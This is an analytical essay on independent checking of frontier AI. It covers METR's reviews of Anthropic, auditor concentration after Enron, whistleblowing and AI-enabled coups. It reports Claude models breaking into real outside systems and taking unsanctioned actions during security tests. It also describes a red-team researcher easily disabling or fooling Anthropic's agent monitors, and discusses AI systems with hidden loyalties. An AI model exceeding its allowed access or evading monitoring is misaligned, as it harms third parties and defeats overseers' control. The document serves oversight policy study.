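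People who check AI could share a blind spot because they use the same model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. To look for more, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. No team of people could have read that many, but if Claude tends to find a certain kind of behaviour unremarkable, it may do so both as the agent and as the reviewer.

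Reviewers can also have the same funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given the research group Epoch AI nearly $35 million since April 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Coefficient's primary funders are investors in Anthropic, and that Coefficient's money has also reached METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, through a programme at the RAND Corporation. This doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding, but two groups with the same funder may choose similar questions and could lose their income at the same time.

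Reviewers who rely on the same data miss whatever that data leaves out. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, so ten outside reviewers working from its results would also have missed the fourth break-in.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's several published reviews of Anthropic's safety claims are the best-documented case of outside checking. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"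 and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. That version included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert outsider with only the public version would probably have been more reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

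Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes, but it can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

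METR published its first results under this arrangement in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR had seen little in October but could publish all its reasoning, whereas in November it saw far more but readers had to take much of it on trust.

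In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report, see the evidence and reach their own conclusions. She says this would also let them judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones. She thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because their safety claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk.

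Even so, outside reviews have uncovered things that the company missed. Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts to give METR, before METR had read them. In an earlier review, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's claim of very low risk, though it accepted the claim because of evidence from elsewhere. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher found, as nobody could have by reading a report, that modest effort was enough to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it can read a model's reasoning.

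Gyges thinks the arrangement is still no meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also uses the companies' models for free, which is worth a lot of money, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The harshest version of this criticism is hard to believe, because METR's published reviews called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a compliant evaluator probably wouldn't do. However, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three of its 2026 reviews. The risk may have been low, or the two organisations may see risk in similar ways, and we can't tell which from the reviews alone.

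### Small evaluators and very large auditors

Organisations that specialise in checking advanced AI are tiny compared with the companies they check. METR had an operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala Digital's nonprofit profile *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, and has about 35 employees, according to Gyges. It has hired since, so it probably spends more now. The British government's AI Security Institute put its funding at about £66 million a year in 2025. Deloitte, the largest accounting network, took in about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, or roughly METR's 2025 budget every hour.

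METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. This protects its independence, but its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has to compete with those companies for staff.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and would survive losing any one client, but in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and a plan to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm whose collapse is often cited as a warning about auditors with other business to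 protect.

### What happened when there were fewer auditors

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. That was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but its Houston office depended on Enron far more. After Enron's fraud came to light in 2001, prosecutors charged Andersen over shredded documents, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. Clients left, and within months it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Mergers had already cut the eight large accounting networks to five, and Andersen's collapse left four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

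After that, large companies had little choice of auditor. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the four networks audited 98% of American public companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Of the very large companies it surveyed, 82% said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. The office still saw no need for immediate action. The economists Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson later estimated that losing one more network would cost American public companies $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year because they would have fewer auditors to choose from, not counting any rise in fees.

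The effect on quality is less clear. In a 2013 comparison of 42 countries, Francis, Michas and Seavey found that companies' reported earnings were more reliable where the four networks together had a larger share of audits, but less reliable where one or two of the four dominated. Newton, Wang and Wilkins found, also in 2013, that companies in American cities with more competition among auditors were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. This is probably because companies choose and pay their own auditors, so competition also makes it easier to find a lenient one.

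The same problem could arise with AI evaluators. If developers choose who checks them, twenty evaluators may just make it easier to avoid the strictest. Competition would work better if someone else chose the evaluator. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.

Having few auditors also weakens the threat of punishing one. In 2005 KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial. An indictment might have left only three large audit networks. A government that relied on two or three AI evaluators would find it similarly hard to close one down.

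Financial audits have a legal force that AI evaluations lack. American public companies must file audited accounts, and an auditor who can't get the necessary evidence can refuse to sign them. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce this, report any recent disagreements and find another. The AI evaluator METR can only publish its findings, and a developer that dislikes them could stop inviting it and continue as before, with some damage to its reputation.

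Mid-sized firms matter more directly in auditing than in AI evaluation. From 2002 to 2006, the Big Four's share of audits at public companies with less than $100 million in revenue fell from 44% to 22%, as they concentrated on bigger clients and smaller auditors took over. The smaller auditors depend on these clients. If larger companies bought the clients, their audits would probably move to the Big Four, and smaller auditors that might have learned to check AI would lose customers they need to grow.

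### People who can refuse

Employees are among the best at detecting corporate wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the press 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the stock-market regulator 7%. No group exposed as many as a fifth, which is good evidence for having many kinds of checkers. In health care, where whistleblowers can collect a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds.

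In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at the telecoms company WorldCom uncovered $3.8 billion of misreported costs that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed.

If each person who knows about some wrongdoing has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person will report it is 99.8% when 300 people know and 15% when eight know. Outsiders could therefore be much less likely to hear of a problem at a company with eight employees and 300 AI agents than at one with the same sales and 300 employees. The example exaggerates the difference, because managers can keep secrets within a small group even in a large firm, and colleagues who share a boss tend to stay silent for the same reasons.

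*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers, so both have to keep enough people willing to cooperate. Once AI does the work, leaders lose that reason to serve people's interests. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each company may replace its staff just to keep up with rivals. People who have lost influence over companies may then find it harder to influence the government, because companies with AI workforces can use their money to shape politics.

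In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe what could happen if somebody did plan it. Anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials have often refused. A leader with an AI workforce might not need their cooperation. The paper's main concerns are AI systems that are openly loyal to one person, systems whose developers secretly built in such a loyalty, and a small group having exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts test for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most capable systems.

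Whether a company's AI agents could replace its employees as witnesses depends on how the developer trains the agents. Three hundred copies of one model have the same dispositions, so either most of them would report a certain kind of wrongdoing or hardly any would. A company that wanted to prevent reports would have to change only one model. Training can also reduce reporting unintentionally, as it seems to have done in the AI companies that Zarov and colleagues tested.

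AI agents do leave better records than employees, because managers can store everything an agent writes but not everything 300 people say to each other in the corridor. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so reading that reasoning was likely to reveal misbehaviour. Evaluators or courts with a right to those records could learn more from them than from a few nervous witnesses. For now the company holds the records and mostly decides who sees them.

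Employees are also an unreliable check. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against a military AI project, and the company let the contract lapse. In November 2023 over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The board was supposed to restrain management, and the employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale, helped defeat it. Mid-sized firms help by giving employees other places to work. Someone who reports an employer usually needs to find another one, and she has more to lose if only three companies employ people with her skills.

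### Checks that don't need a middle

States, nonprofits and newspapers can provide many independent checks on AI without mid-sized manufacturers. The evaluators with the closest view of advanced AI today are METR, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, and a government institute. Neither would shrink if firms with 100 to 499 employees did. Fifty organisations with METR's 2025 budget would cost about $410 million a year, less than Nvidia's average daily revenue last quarter. Finding staff with the right skills would be harder than finding the money.

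Critics outside the companies have had some effect too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts how Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode listed Anthropic's recent failings in October. They included a letter telling Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a configuration error, a claim the company later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length, accepted that the company could have handled some of these matters better, and said that companies of its size ought to face harsh criticism almost daily.

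This is a strong reply to the fear that oversight would collapse without mid-sized firms. But replacing one kind of checker with another changes what gets noticed, since an evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities won't see the everyday changes that business customers do. A government can also hardly be an independent check on itself, so when it misuses AI, those who might object are mainly journalists, courts, nonprofits and firms rich enough not to fear losing a contract.

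Hugging Face, a company with a few hundred employees, shows how a mid-sized firm can help check AI. The test agents that broke into its systems in July gave it first-hand evidence of how such agents behave, and Anthropic is now in early discussions with it about evaluation work. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues that evaluators need tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. Evaluators should also test the software around the model, because better software can let a weaker model beat a stronger one. However, Hugging Face's investors include Amazon and Google, which also own stakes in Anthropic.

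### Many checkers or many developers

People who want more pluralism in AI may mean either more organisations that can inspect it or more companies that build it, and these have different effects. Having fewer mid-sized firms would hardly change the number of companies building the most advanced AI, because almost none of those companies are mid-sized.

More developers give customers more choice, as open-weight models already do, and make it harder for one company to have the strongest AI to itself. Such a monopoly is one of the three dangers that most worry Davidson and colleagues. But each developer is also another place where something can go wrong. If each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 6% with three developers and 33% with twenty. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman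 model an AI race in which competition can also raise the risk at each developer, since a team that expects to lose narrowly is tempted to skimp on safety. In their model, extra teams can make disaster more likely, and teams take more risks when they know how capable the others are.

Their second result helps to explain Anthropic's redactions. To judge the danger, the public needs to see evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research, but the same evidence shows rivals which methods work. A company with more rivals has more reason to hide it, so adding developers can make each one harder to check. Cotra argues that rivals should learn about one another's safety methods, because companies can't copy good practice from reports that leave out the details. In the model, the race speeds up when companies know about one another's capabilities, so an evaluator could publish what it learns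 about safeguards in full and be more careful with evidence about capabilities. The two are hard to separate, though, for AI that does AI research.

Checkers can also fail. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that a single outside partner had built and wrongly connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5, which was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and that some of those actions affected real people and organisations. Every evaluator with deep access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive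 information.

These failures are a reason to give evaluators better security and safer test systems, and perhaps to limit how many of them hold a company's most sensitive material. They are a weaker argument against adding evaluators than against adding developers, because an evaluator doesn't gain customers by building a stronger model. More developers would also stretch the existing evaluators. METR has six people inside Anthropic. The same coverage would take 18 people at three developers and 60 at ten, almost twice METR's entire staff.
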